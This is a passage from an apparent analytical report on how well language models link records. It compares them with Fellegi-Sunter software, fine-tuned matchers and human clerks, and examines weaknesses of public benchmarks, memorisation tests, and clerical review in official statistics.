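Claude Opus 4.5 is newer than GPT-4o but scored 3.5 points lower. It rarely accepted a false match but rejected 8% of the true ones. The prompt told the models to look for conflicts between the records and answer yes unless they found one. Smith and colleagues observe that language models tend to reject pairs over small discrepancies, such as a date off by one, and over names in different scripts. Opus may have followed the instruction to look for conflicts more strictly than GPT-4o. An automatic search for a better prompt raised Opus's F1 by only 0.2 points, so the prompt's wording is not the whole explanation. Analysts could re-examine a few hundred of the pairs Opus rejected to see how often it had found a real conflict that they had missed.

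The team tested Opus on about 9,800 pairs, so sampling error can't explain its result. Other models had far fewer pairs. GPT-5.2 Pro answered 800 and got 18 wrong, for an accuracy of 97.8% with a 95% interval from about 96.5% to 98.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy of 98.4% lies within that interval, so the results don't establish which of the two is better.

A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, much smaller than the best model, did nearly as well, with an F1 of 98.2%. Anyone can download it and run it without sending data to a company. But it took about 70 seconds per pair, so working through all 755,540 pairs one at a time would take about 20 months, whereas a logistic regression with 18 features needs almost no computing.

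### How OpenSanctions uses language models

OpenSanctions has kept its matching software while testing language models. Its *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes experiments in which the software proposes pairs of records and two language models then judge each pair. One model acts as an analyst, and the other looks for reasons to distrust the analyst's decision. If their judgments differ, a person decides.

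Previously, people had to judge by hand every candidate pair without perfect structured evidence, and they never got to most of the less obvious ones. Language models now examine many more of these pairs, and OpenSanctions reports fewer duplicate profiles as a result. This is mostly a gain in labour, since the additional correct links come from pairs that people had no time to examine rather than pairs they had misjudged.

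Fewer pairs match further down the list of candidates, so a 99% F1 is less reassuring there. If one pair in ten matched and the error rates stayed the same, GPT-4o's precision would fall from 98.8% to about 73%, and the old matcher's to about 15%. Requiring two models to agree would raise precision above 98% if their mistakes were independent, but two models that read the same records will often make the same mistake. The second model and the human reviewer are therefore sensible precautions.

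OpenSanctions gives two cases in which the models prevented a wrong merge, and argues that matching on structured fields would have caught neither. In one, the records described deputy members of the village councils of Schlins and Schruns in Austria. The titles were otherwise identical, and the software gave them a similarity score of 0.97. This case doesn't really require a language model, because a program that ignores the words the titles share would compare only the village names, which differ in two of seven letters, a similarity of 71%. Logic-v2 treats company names similarly. The other case is more convincing. Two records of Chinese politicians agreed on name, birth month and ethnicity but listed different provincial delegations, and telling them apart requires knowledge that each province elects its own delegates.

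The models also make mistakes that a clerk would not. Some treated it as doubtful that a defence minister could later become prime minister. If the models' decisions enter the public collection of labelled pairs, later versions of the benchmark will partly measure agreement between language models, unless OpenSanctions marks which labels came from people.

### One name and no other fields

Political scientists often have even less to work with than OpenSanctions, such as a list of names and nothing else. *EnsembleLink* compares its own matcher with fastLink and fuzzylink on four tasks of this kind. For each name, it retrieves up to 30 candidates with similar meanings and up to 30 with similar sequences of letters. A small language model then reads the name together with each candidate, and the matcher returns the candidate with the highest score. These are the percentages of names that each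 method linked correctly:

| Task | fastLink | fuzzylink, re-implemented | EnsembleLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled US cities to census places | 71.3% | 71.7% | 90.1% |
| Election candidates to voter records | 23.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| Organisations to campaign donors | 28.2% | 92.2% | 96.1% |
| Party names to their English translations | 9.6% | 39.1% | 84.3% |

fastLink's 23.0% says little about fastLink, which gets its strength from combining several fields. With a single field, even its way of estimating the weights breaks down. One field with three levels of agreement gives only two independent frequencies, but there are five unknowns (two for m, two for u, and the share of pairs that match). The software can't learn from such data what a match looks like.

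fastLink also can't rank candidates finely, because it gives every pair at the same agreement level the same match probability. Suppose a candidate called Tim Walsh appears in the voter file as Timothy James Walsh. The two names have a Jaro-Winkler score of about 0.73, which fastLink counts as disagreement under its default settings. A stranger called Jim Walsh scores 0.93, a partial agreement, and so ranks higher. In an ordinary linkage, the date of birth and address would correct this. On party names, fastLink did slightly worse than exact matching, which found 10.2%, probably because fastLink puts identical and nearly identical names on the same level and can't rank one above the other.

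An analyst who had to use fastLink for this task would split the names into first, middle and last, add a table of nicknames, and search only among voters in the candidate's city. The last step alone seems to make a large difference. When fuzzylink's developer ran fastLink on candidates from the same source, but compared each only with voters who had the same last name and city, fastLink found 63.1% of the true matches at 93.3% precision.

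The low score for fastLink still shows that someone with only a list of names, who runs the standard package without preparing the data, will get poor results. EnsembleLink would save that person a good deal of work. It runs on an ordinary computer, and on the candidate task a model with 22 million parameters, much smaller than the one it normally uses, also reached 99.0%.

### A re-implemented baseline

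fuzzylink should be a stronger competitor, since it learns from labels that a large language model provides. But the version in this comparison is a re-implementation, and on party names it performed far worse than the original. Its developer had reported a recall of 97.6% and a precision of 91.5% on party names from the same database, while the re-implementation linked 39.1% correctly.

Most of the difference probably comes from the size of the search. The original evaluation handled each country separately and compared only parties that had stood in the same election, about seven or eight at a time. The re-implementation searched the parties of all 32 countries at once. It also used GPT-4o-mini for the labels, while the original used the larger GPT-4o. The measures differ too, because the original could return several matches for one party and so had more chances to include the right one.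 Giving every method the same search is reasonable, and *EnsembleLink* states this rule openly. But 39.1% is fuzzylink's result on a harder task than the one its developer set, and a reader who sees only the table could take it for fuzzylink's normal performance.

In *EnsembleLink*, limiting the search to the right country raised accuracy on party names from 84.3% to 92.6%. Adding a language model with 8 billion parameters instead, to choose among the best candidates using information about political parties learned in training, raised it only to 89.4%. Many countries have a Socialist Party, and a country field separates them more reliably than a larger model does. The table gives no results for fastLink or fuzzylink with the country restriction, and fuzzylink might well match EnsembleLink if it were applied.

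Using more fields can reduce accuracy. When *EnsembleLink* restricted the search in the candidate task to voters with a matching last name, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 96.0%, because blocking excluded the right record for some people whose last names differed between the files.

On two of the four tasks, the lead over fuzzylink is too small to mean much. The candidate test has about 200 names, so the difference between 96.5% and 99.0% is five people. The organisation test has about 100, and the difference is four organisations. The 18-point lead on cities is much more reliable because that task has 2,500 labelled pairs.

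### When every name must get an answer

Because *EnsembleLink* scores only the single best guess for every name, fastLink and fuzzylink gain nothing from being able to leave doubtful records unlinked.

On a bibliographic benchmark, *EnsembleLink* reports that its matcher picked a correct record for 97.9% of queries when it had to choose one. When it had to decide which candidate pairs were matches, its F1 was 89.0% at the best of three thresholds and 77.8% at the strictest. The 97.9% is not directly comparable with the F1 scores, but the difference between the two F1 scores shows that the matcher needs a well-chosen threshold, and a new user without labelled pairs has no obvious way to find one.

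The organisation task shows how a forced choice could lower precision. In the original study, fuzzylink searched for donor records for 1,388 organisations and found them for 437. Suppose the other 951 had none. A matcher that links 96.1% of the 437 correctly, but must also pick a record for each of the other 951, would make 420 correct links and 968 false ones. Its precision would be 30%, although its accuracy on the benchmark is 96.1%.

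## Public matching benchmarks: easy pairs and answers seen in training

Most claims that language models match records better than older methods rest on a few public datasets of products and publications. Abt-Buy pairs 1,081 products from one retailer's catalogue with 1,092 from another's. Amazon-Google does the same for software, where two records may differ only in the version of Windows. DBLP-Scholar links 2,616 entries in a computer-science bibliography to 64,263 records from Google Scholar. WDC Products contains offers from online shops and comes in versions with different shares of hard cases.

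Scores on public matching benchmarks can be misleading because many of the pairs are so easy that a crude rule gets them right, and because the answers have been on the web long enough that language models may have been trained on them.

### How well a crude rule does

Papadakis, Kirielle and Christen (2023), in *A Critical Re-evaluation of Benchmark Datasets for (Deep) Learning-Based Matching Algorithms*, examined 13 standard datasets, but not WDC Products. As a minimal baseline, they built eight matchers that compare two records using simple measures, such as the share of words in common. Each matcher uses the training pairs to set the best threshold for every measure, selects the best measure on a second set of pairs, and applies that measure and its threshold to the test pairs. It never combines measures, so it is cruder than a method that adds up match weights.

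They then ran seven more complex methods, five of them neural networks. They count a dataset as challenging if the best complex method beats the best crude one by more than 5 points of F1 but still falls more than 5 points short of a perfect score.

| Dataset | Best crude matcher | Best complex method | Gain in points | Room left in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abt-Buy | 49.2% | 89.3% | 40.1 | 10.7 |
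| Amazon-Google | 54.1% | 74.8% | 20.6 | 25.3 |
| Walmart-Amazon | 67.8% | 85.0% | 17.2 | 15.0 |
| DBLP-Scholar | 88.6% | 95.9% | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Beers | 87.5% | 84.9% | −2.7 | 12.5 |
| Restaurants | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Only four of the 13 datasets meet both conditions: Abt-Buy, Amazon-Google and two versions of Walmart-Amazon, one of which has values deliberately moved into the wrong field. In the restaurant data, a single threshold on shared words classifies every test pair correctly.

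Two measures that need no trained matcher gave similar results. The first is the best F1 that a threshold on word overlap can reach when it is chosen using all the labels, and it exceeded 0.8 on six datasets. The second averages 17 statistics on how much the matches and non-matches overlap.

General rankings of language models have included weak datasets. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad test suite, averages its entity-matching score over Abt-Buy, the beer dataset and a dataset of songs with misplaced values. The beer and song datasets fail Papadakis and colleagues' conditions, yet they make up two-thirds of the score. The beer test has only 14 true matches, so finding one more or one fewer changes recall by 7 points.

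The result on Abt-Buy is much better evidence for language models. A fine-tuned language model scored highest, at 89.3%, while the best method without a neural network, a random forest, reached 51.3%. Easy pairs can't explain a gap that large. On DBLP-Scholar, the random forest came within 3 points of the best language model. Language models' advantage in accuracy is therefore well supported for messy product descriptions but small for tidy bibliographic records.

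ZeroER, a classical method, did badly for a different reason. It needs no labelled pairs and extends the expectation-maximisation approach used in Fellegi-Sunter software. It scored 2.6% on Abt-Buy, although its developers had reported 52%, because Papadakis and colleagues replaced its handmade blocking with the candidate pairs they gave every other method. This treated all the methods equally, but someone using ZeroER in practice would keep the blocking, so the 2.6% greatly understates what the method can do.

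*Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution* (Karapiperis, Papadakis and Koubarakis, 2026) points out that the measures of difficulty depend entirely on shared words. (George Papadakis is an author of both papers.) By word overlap, "PS5" and "PlayStation 5" look like different products, while two phones that differ only in "128GB" and "256GB" look nearly identical. A language model easily matches the first pair, but an embedding may fail to separate the second. A dataset that is hard for a rule based on word overlap can therefore be easy for a language model.

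### Where the easy pairs come from

A matching dataset contains only the pairs that somebody chose to include, and for most of the standard datasets that choice is undocumented. Papadakis and colleagues rebuilt several of them from the original files using one documented blocking method, which they set to keep about 90% of the true matches. In Walmart-Amazon, the share of pairs that match fell from 9.4% to 1.8%, and the best F1 fell from 85.0% to 71.7%. In Abt-Buy, the share fell from 10.7% to 2.9%, but the best F1 rose slightly, to 91.4%, so a lower share of matches doesn't always make a test harder.

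DBLP-ACM, another bibliographic dataset, is the clearest case of padding. Blocking alone left 2,294 pairs, of which 95% were matches, so a matcher had few non-matches left to reject. In the standard version, only 18% of the pairs match, and most of the non-matches must be obvious.

Researchers still build easy tests. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) takes the true matches from Abt-Buy and adds an equal number of non-matches drawn at random from the two catalogues. A random pair might be a television and a coffee grinder, and nearly any method will reject that pair. High precision on such a test doesn't show that a method can tell two similar televisions apart.

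Reducing a test set also changes its scores. *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (2023), an influential early study of models given no labelled pairs, kept all 206 matches in the Abt-Buy test set but only 1,000 of its 1,710 non-matches. A matcher that finds 90% of the matches and wrongly accepts 2% of the non-matches would have an F1 of 87% on the full set and 90% on the reduced one. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, and a three-point difference is as large as many published improvements.

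The 2023 study compared six language models with fine-tuned matchers such as Ditto. Karapiperis and colleagues credit this line of work with showing that language models can match records without task-specific training data. They object that the models judged only pre-filtered pairs, so the tests left out blocking and the many doubtful pairs it lets through.

### A large model against a small one

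The usual baseline in these comparisons is Ditto, a fine-tuned matcher from 2020. It builds on RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, while the newer models compared with it often have billions. When a newer model scores higher, the comparison can't show whether that is because of how it matches records or because it is larger and more recent.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scale and Generation*, separated these explanations by using a single family of models, Qwen3. They fine-tuned three kinds of matcher from three variants of the model at three sizes, on nine datasets with five repetitions, for a total of 1,215 runs. The bi-encoder turns each record into numbers separately and compares the results. The other two kinds read both records together. The cross-encoder, which is Ditto's design, ends in a classifier that gives a score, and the generative matcher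 writes "yes" or "no" as a chatbot would.

On seven of the nine datasets, the cross-encoder and the generative matcher performed almost equally well. At the largest size, 8 billion parameters, their average F1 scores were 86.7% and 86.9%. Writing out an answer therefore does not generally improve accuracy when the training pairs resemble the test pairs.

The team also ran Ditto itself and GPT-4.1-mini, which received no labelled pairs. These are the F1 scores on four of the datasets:

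| Dataset | Ditto | GPT-4.1-mini, no labelled pairs | Cross-encoder, 0.6 billion | Cross-encoder, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abt-Buy | 84.7% | 87.2% | 93.0% | 94.9% |
| DBLP-Scholar | 94.9% | 87.4% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| WDC Products, 20% hard cases | 76.4% | 87.3% | 84.8% | 88.7% |
| WDC Products, 80% hard cases | 57.9% | 82.2% | 77.0% | 83.2% |

A paper that compared only GPT-4.1-mini and Ditto could report that a general-purpose language model beats the established matcher on three of four datasets. Across all nine datasets, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 82.0% and Ditto 73.2%. But the smallest cross-encoder, which uses Ditto's design with a newer and somewhat larger model, averaged 83.0%, so updating the baseline removes GPT-4.1-mini's average lead.

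GPT-4.1-mini still came within a point of a matcher trained on up to 8,000 labelled pairs. This supports the claim that it saves labour, since labelling thousands of pairs takes a long time, but not the claim that it uses the evidence better.

Ditto's average of 57.9% on the hardest version of WDC Products should also be read with caution, because its five runs had a standard deviation of 21 points. A program that answers yes to every pair would score 20% on this test. If one run had done this, the other four would have averaged about 67%, and the standard deviation would be close to the one reported. Anyone using Ditto would notice such a failure on the validation pairs and train again.

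Ditto's score on Abt-Buy has varied widely depending on who ran it. Its developers reported 89.3%, and Zhang and colleagues measured 84.7%. Papadakis and colleagues got at most 42.1%, which they attribute to running Ditto without outside knowledge and without two of its optimisations. A language model that scored 85% would be below the first result, roughly equal to the second and about double the third.

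### When new data differ from the training data

Generative matchers had a clear advantage on the other two datasets, where the test pairs differed from the training pairs. One contains book records whose fields vary. In 82% of the matching test pairs, the two records had a combination of fields that never occurred in training. At 8 billion parameters, the generative matcher reached an F1 of 91.5%, while the cross-encoder reached 65.1% because it missed about half of the matches. When Zhang and colleagues redistributed the pairs so that only 17% had unfamiliar combinations, both kinds of matcher scored about 97%.

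The other dataset contains films. Fewer than 1% of the non-matching pairs in the training set had the same title, so a matcher could learn that an identical title means the same film. In the test set, 29% of the non-matching pairs had the same title. One such pair is two records titled *From Time to Time*, with the same director and running time but different years.

Larger models relied on this shortcut more. The cross-encoder's precision fell from 96.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 76.4% at 8 billion, and the generative matcher's from 90.9% to 83.7%. After the team evened out the share of identical titles, precision was about 97% or higher at every size. This is good evidence that the shortcut caused the decline, but it comes from one dataset, and the largest cross-encoder's precision varied by 19 points between runs.

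The team also trained each 8-billion-parameter matcher on one dataset and tested it on the others. The generative matcher averaged an F1 of 73.8%, the cross-encoder 64.9% and the bi-encoder 30.3%. Someone linking a new collection of records, with no labelled pairs from it, faces the same task. The results therefore support the claim that generative models need less preparation for each new collection, which is more relevant to misuse than a tie on Abt-Buy. They also suggest that evaluators should test smaller models before assuming the largest is the most capable linker.

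### What a model may already know

A model can score well because of what it saw in training, but some kinds of prior knowledge are a legitimate part of the ability to link records.

| Prior knowledge | Example | Method that benefits | Effect on claims of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | The published list of which Abt products match which Buy products | Language model | Invalidates claims of accuracy |
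| Records | The text of both catalogues, without the links | Language model | May inflate accuracy on new records |
| Entities that appear in both training and test pairs | The same camera in both sets | Fine-tuned matcher | Can hide real uplift on new entities |
| General knowledge | "PS5" means PlayStation 5 | Language model | None, if the evaluation's targets are as well known as real ones |

The problem in the third row puts language models at a disadvantage. Papadakis and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found many entities in both the training and test pairs of standard datasets, and found that matchers did poorly on entities they hadn't met. This overlap can help a fine-tuned baseline but not a language model that received no training pairs. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem on WDC Products by choosing versions in which no test entity occurs in training.

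Language models are useful for linkage partly because of their general knowledge. In *Cost-Efficient RAG for Entity Matching with LLMs*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of two records for a restaurant called Yujean Kang's. One lists it as an Asian restaurant in Los Angeles, and the other as a Chinese restaurant in Pasadena. A model rejected the match until the team supplied facts from the public database Wikidata, including that Pasadena is in Los Angeles County and that a Chinese restaurant is a kind of Asian restaurant. On two datasets with ambiguous or sparse records, models that weren't given such facts had precision above 90% but found only about half of the matches.

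An analyst could give an older method the same facts in two tables, one of places and one of cuisines. Comparing the language model with that method would show whether the model's advantage comes from having the knowledge or from using it well.

### Tests for memory and what they miss

The most direct test for memorisation is to have a model continue the dataset. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, a study of data cleaning, in which a model repairs errors in a table, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models ten consecutive rows and asked for the next one. On a table of hospitals, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly supplied 47% of the values that weren't already in the ten rows. A model could predict many of the values from patterns in the table without having memorised it. When the team removed those values, accuracy fell to 2.1% (3 of 144).

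This test can also miss memorized matches, because a model may have learned that two records match without being able to reproduce either of them. Conversely, reproducing a row of Abt-Buy wouldn't show that the model has learned the row's match, because the catalogues and the list of matches are separate files.

Another approach is to alter the records. Yang and colleagues replaced the hospitals' names and locations with invented ones, leaving the other values and the positions of the errors unchanged. They also built a fresh table from the official registry of July 2026. These are DeepSeek-V4-Pro's F1 scores for repairing names and locations:

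| Table | F1 |
|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 0.88 |
| Fresh records from July 2026 | 0.95 |
| Invented names made of English words | 0.50 |
| Invented names made of meaningless syllables | 0.16 |

The model did even better on the fresh records than on the benchmark, so it can't have relied on memorised benchmark records, though the first and last rows of the table alone might suggest that it did. The invented names prevented it from using information about real hospitals. Altering names in a matching test would similarly remove legitimate knowledge along with any memorised answers.

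Rewording has the opposite weakness, because a model can still benefit from having seen the original answers. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, created 2,048 sets of programming tasks that a model could solve only by guessing or by having learned a private fact. He trained two copies of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, so for every task one copy had seen the answer and the other hadn't. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, averaging 6.33. The average gain was still 6.28 points on reworded tasks and 4.05 on restructured ones.

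Suppose a researcher compared such a model's scores on the original and the reworded tasks and took the difference as the effect of leakage. The estimate would be about 0.05 points, when the true effect was more than 6. A matching model that does equally well after someone rephrases the product descriptions could therefore still have learned the answers. (The size of the gain applies only to this experiment, in which training repeated each fact 64 times.)

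Testing on records and labels newer than the model's training data avoids both problems, but new records often describe old entities. In Yang and colleagues' fresh table, 33 of the 34 hospitals also appear in the original benchmark. New records may also be easier or harder to match than the old ones, so a change in score can't be attributed to memorization alone. Models trained later may also have seen the new dataset.

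A canary is a unique random string that a publisher puts into a dataset. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data included a file that contained it. The test can't detect copies of the dataset that have had the string removed, and a developer may filter out the string but keep the data. It also can't be used on datasets published without a canary.

None of these tests directly measures whether a model has memorised match labels. A direct test could use pairs that the benchmark labels wrongly, such as two different cameras marked as the same. A careful matcher would usually disagree with those labels, so a model that agreed with them much more often than human reviewers did would probably have seen the answers.

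### How common exposure has become

Evidence from other kinds of benchmark suggests that evaluators should take seriously the possibility that a model saw the test answers in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests four public base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) on 20 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Each model answered a question and then kept writing. A test item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced its full question and reference answer word for word without having been shown them.

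ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the items in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average across all benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and its rank dropped from first to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

The correction is too harsh on models that might have answered many leaked items correctly anyway, but its matching rule is so strict that it also misses some leaks. By this rule, only 6% of HumanEval+ had leaked to ERNIE, even though HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems with different reference solutions.

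The evidence that exposure is growing is weaker than the evidence that it exists. It consists mainly of ERNIE's results and a comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with its predecessor. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included test rules that nobody had given it, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

None of the 20 benchmarks tests record matching, so these rates don't apply to Abt-Buy. But Abt-Buy and its labels have been public for years, and models clearly differ a great deal in how much benchmark data they saw in training. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem when they compare cross-encoders with generative matchers, because they build both from the same model family, whose members have presumably seen much the same data. GPT-4.1-mini's lead over Ditto could still reflect exposure to the benchmark, because those two models had very different training data.

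### Does a gain from reasoning rule out memory?

The same uncertainty applies to the results of Lermen and colleagues. They argue that memory alone can't explain these results, because more reasoning effort improved them. Whatever the model remembered was available at both effort settings, so the 9 points of recall that extra effort added on LinkedIn at 99% precision require something besides stored answers. But this doesn't show how much of the 36% recall at low effort came from memory.

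The extra points may also depend on familiar material. In Yang and colleagues' hospital table, moving from the 7-billion to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 raised the repair score from 0.22 to 0.55 for real names, but only from 0.02 to 0.03 for meaningless ones. This example varies model size rather than reasoning effort, but it shows that a large improvement can be largely confined to things a model already knows.

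Lermen and colleagues also claim that memorization does not reduce the privacy threat. That holds if the model has memorized someone's posts, because it can use them against a person who has never revealed their name. But if it has memorized that a particular Hacker News user linked to a particular LinkedIn profile, the test overstates the threat, because people who keep their accounts separate have published no such link for a model to learn.

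## Official statistics: language models as reviewers of doubtful pairs

In most of the comparisons so far, the older method was software working alone, but statistical offices rarely link records that way. Their software classifies the clear pairs and people decide the doubtful ones, so an agent that beats the software may still do worse than the software and the people together. Reviewing the doubtful pairs is also the slow and expensive part of the process, which makes it an obvious job for a language model.

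### How an office reviews pairs

To find out how many people the census of England and Wales missed, the Office for National Statistics runs a separate coverage survey and looks for each respondent in the census. The UK Statistics Authority's *EAP163 Quality Control and Quality Assurance Strategy for 2021 Census to CCS* (2022) sets out the order of work. Software first links records that satisfy exact rules, then links pairs with high match scores. Clerks judge the pairs with middling scores, then look at households where only some members have a match. Finally, they search lists of the best remaining candidates for each person still unmatched.

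According to the Office for National Statistics, the software matched 93.1% of person records, and 50 clerks helped to raise this to 97.3%. The office says it could not have met its targets for both precision and recall without the clerks. The increase matters because a respondent with no match looks like someone the census missed, and the share of people without a match fell from 6.9% to 2.7%.

Clerks also measure the quality of the links. They check a sample from each matching method to estimate the false-link rate for that method and then for the whole exercise. To estimate missed matches, they take a sample of survey records that nobody could match and search the census for them again, according to the UK Statistics Authority's 2021 version of the strategy. Scotland's Census reports that this kind of checking found matches that clerical review had left unlinked, so staff added further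 rounds of review.

Statistical offices had ways to save clerks' time before language models were available. The UK Statistics Authority's *Census to census matching strategy 2021* (2022) proposes an algorithm for finding people who answered the census twice, which accepts or rejects the clear-cut cases without a clerk. A study of how much labour a language model saves should therefore start from the pairs that such an algorithm leaves undecided.

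Sampling also saves time. In *Designing An Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review Strategy*, Lam, Blanco and colleagues (2026) treat clerical review as a survey of pairs. They sort the pairs into bands by match probability, then divide each band by which fields agree and how ambiguous the records are. The office chooses a margin of error for each band, and a single setting scales all the margins to fit the budget.

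The margins of error determine how many pairs must be checked. In a band where half the pairs match, estimating the match rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,070 pairs. Where 99% match, the same margin takes about 40 pairs, but an office that gets most of its links from that band may want a margin of half a point, which takes about 1,500.

Lam and colleagues tested the design on 50,000 records, from which Splink had produced about 478,000 candidate pairs. The error in the overall estimate was 4.2% when clerks reviewed 23% of the pairs (about 110,000) and 9.3% when they reviewed 7% (about 33,000). The smaller review concentrated on the records with the most ambiguous candidates. Its estimates stayed good in the highest bands and got worse mainly in the middle ones, where a language model would do most of its reviewing. An office that uses the smaller review to check a language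 model will therefore have less reliable estimates for the pairs that matter most to the check.

### How accurate the reviewers are

The Office for National Statistics' *Quality issues related to linkage of administrative data* gives precision for two exercises. One linked the census to the coverage survey, and the other linked both to an index that the office had built from health, school and university records.

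| Files | Automatic links | Clerks' links | All links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census to coverage survey | 99.995% | 99.352% | 99.963% |
| Census and survey to administrative index | 100% (assumed) | 92.2% to 95.6% | 99.4% to 99.7% |

(The same paper gives the precision target for the first exercise as 99.99%, which the result would have missed. The limits that the office quotes from 2011, 650 wrong links and 1,629 missed ones, imply a target of 99.9%.)

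The first row implies that clerks made about 5% of the links but nearly 90% of the false ones. They review only the pairs that the software can't decide, so this doesn't mean they are worse than the software. For the same reason, a language model's accuracy on a whole file can't be compared with a clerk's accuracy on the hard pairs.

The clerks' false-link rate was 7 to 12 times higher with administrative data, mostly because the records contained less information for judging a match. The office illustrates this with an invented man going through a divorce. The census lists him as Johnathan Smith-Jones, married, and the survey lists him as John Smith, divorced, with a different address and a birth year that differs by one. A clerk can still link the two, because both records give the same address a year earlier and the same ten-year-old son. Health and education records contain neither the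 earlier address nor the son, and there could easily be two John Smiths in the area.

Reviewers can also check each other. *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?* (Bailey, Cole and colleagues, 2020) describes how the LIFE-M project did this when linking the birth certificates of 42,869 boys from Ohio and North Carolina to the 1940 US census. Reviewers trained for about 30 hours, until they agreed with an answer key 95% of the time. Two of them considered each boy independently, and if they disagreed, three others decided. Reviewers were to reject any link they weren't completely certain of.

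If each reviewer were wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, this procedure would leave only about 0.3% of decisions wrong. Outside checks found many more errors, evidently because two reviewers who look at the same misleading records often make the same mistake. Research assistants at Brigham Young University, who used additional sources and didn't know what LIFE-M had decided, disagreed with 16 of 241 links, or 6.6%. Users of the genealogy website FamilySearch disagreed with 3.3% of another 1,043. Bailey and colleagues combine the two into a false-link rate of about 3.9%.

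### Hand links against algorithms in historical censuses

Economic historians have compared people with algorithms more thoroughly than anyone else, because old censuses are public and include names. Bailey and colleagues ran several widely used algorithms on the LIFE-M boys. When an algorithm and the hand links disagreed, reviewers looked at the case again without knowing which link came from the algorithm. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of all the boys whom each method linked correctly.

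| Method | Boys linked | False links | Linked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reviewers | 45% | 4% | 43% |
| Rules for uncommon names | 28% | 25% | 21% |
| Rules that also link more common names | 42% | 32% | 29% |
| Regression trained on hand links | 52% | 29% | 37% |
| Expectation-maximisation, cautious | 28% | 15% | 24% |
| Expectation-maximisation, lenient | 46% | 37% | 29% |

The reviewers made more correct links than any algorithm and had a far lower rate of false links. On this evidence, a language model that beat every algorithm in the table could still perform much worse than trained people.

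Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues (2019) disagree, concluding in *Automated Linking of Historical Data* that automatic methods perform well and can keep false links below 5%. Both teams have a stake in the answer, since Bailey runs LIFE-M and members of the other team developed every algorithm in the table except the rules for uncommon names.

The figure of 5% comes from linking the 1910 and 1920 censuses. One of the algorithms linked about 11 million men, and FamilySearch users had also linked 3.39 million of them. The two agreed 95.2% of the time. But this check leaves out everyone the users hadn't linked, including men who had died or emigrated by 1920, so it can't detect a false link between a dead man and a living stranger. The LIFE-M comparison counts such links, and more than half of its boys had no hand link.

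Abramitzky and colleagues linked boys from Iowa's 1915 census to the 1940 census and counted a link as correct if it agreed with the hand links. The precision they measured depended on which boys they included. Among boys whom the hand linkers had found, every algorithm had a precision of at least 88%. When they included the other boys, average precision was 85% and the lowest was 70%.

Another difference is that LIFE-M links a sample to a full census. Suppose there are two John Smiths, only one of them is in the sample, and he emigrates. An algorithm that starts from the sample finds one John Smith on each side and links the two records, even though they belong to different men. If it started from a full census, it would find two John Smiths there and could make no link.

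Abramitzky and colleagues object that a missing hand link doesn't prove an algorithm wrong, since the reviewers may have been too cautious. The blind review partly answers this, because reviewers could accept an algorithm's link where LIFE-M had made none, though people trained to reject anything uncertain may still have rejected some correct links. Bailey and colleagues also built artificial data in which they knew every true link. The algorithms' false-link rates on that data were 11% to 33%, which reviewers' caution can't explain. Most likely, both teams measured correctly and the false-link rate depends heavily on how many people have a true match to find.

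Abramitzky and colleagues' experiment on Union Army veterans is their most useful for judging language models. Genealogists had linked the veterans to the 1900 census using pension files and other sources, sometimes spending days on one man. An undergraduate and a professor then tried to link the same men using only name, year of birth and place of birth. They found about 63% of the true matches, and about 25% of their links were false. An algorithm trained on their decisions did about as well. The genealogists' advantage therefore seems to come mainly from their extra sources, and a language model that sees only those three fields faces much the same limit as the professor.

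In these studies, between 1% and 25% of reviewers' links were false, depending on the records, the instructions and the benchmark, so there is no single human standard to compare language models with.

Reviewers are also slow. Abramitzky and colleagues' assistants made four or five links a minute, and at that rate linking 40 million men twice would take more than 30 years. Newer work avoids this delay by using links that volunteers have already made. Buckles, Haws and colleagues (2023), in *Breakthroughs in Historical Record Linking Using Genealogy Data*, start from 317 million links that FamilySearch users made while researching their families, often with private knowledge such as a grandmother's maiden name. In a hand check of 440 of these links, 98% were correct. The team trained a decision-tree model on the users' links, added links from other projects, and settled disagreements between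 methods.

The result, called the Census Tree, links 69% to 86% of men and 58% to 79% of women between one census and the next. According to the Census Tree website, a dataset that uses the older kind of rules, which can't link women, links 20% to 30% of men. A study that tests a language model only against those rules would use a baseline that a conventional machine-learning model has already far surpassed.

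Even the newer methods link records for some groups much more often than for others. In *Advancing the Frontier for Linking Subgroups in U.S. Census Records*, Haws, Buckles and Price (2025) find that several racial minorities and immigrant groups have less than half the match rate of US-born white people. The Office for National Statistics has also found Asian, Black and mixed ethnic groups harder to link. A language model that better handles the ways people spell and shorten foreign names might help most with these groups, but the gain might not show in an average over the whole population.

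### A language model's verdict as fallible evidence

Hanan Ather of Statistics Canada combines a statistical office's linkage software with a language model in *LLM-Assisted Record Linkage* (2025), which appeared in full in the *Statistical Journal of the IAOS* in 2026. The Fellegi-Sunter model scores every pair of records, and the office accepts the high-scoring pairs and rejects the low-scoring ones as usual. The language model judges only the pairs in between, answering yes or no to whether the two records refer to the same entity.

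The office first estimates the model's sensitivity, the share of true matches to which the model answers yes, and its specificity, the share of non-matches to which it answers no. The office then uses Bayes' rule to combine the model's answer with the match probability from the software, and a person reviews the pairs that are still doubtful.

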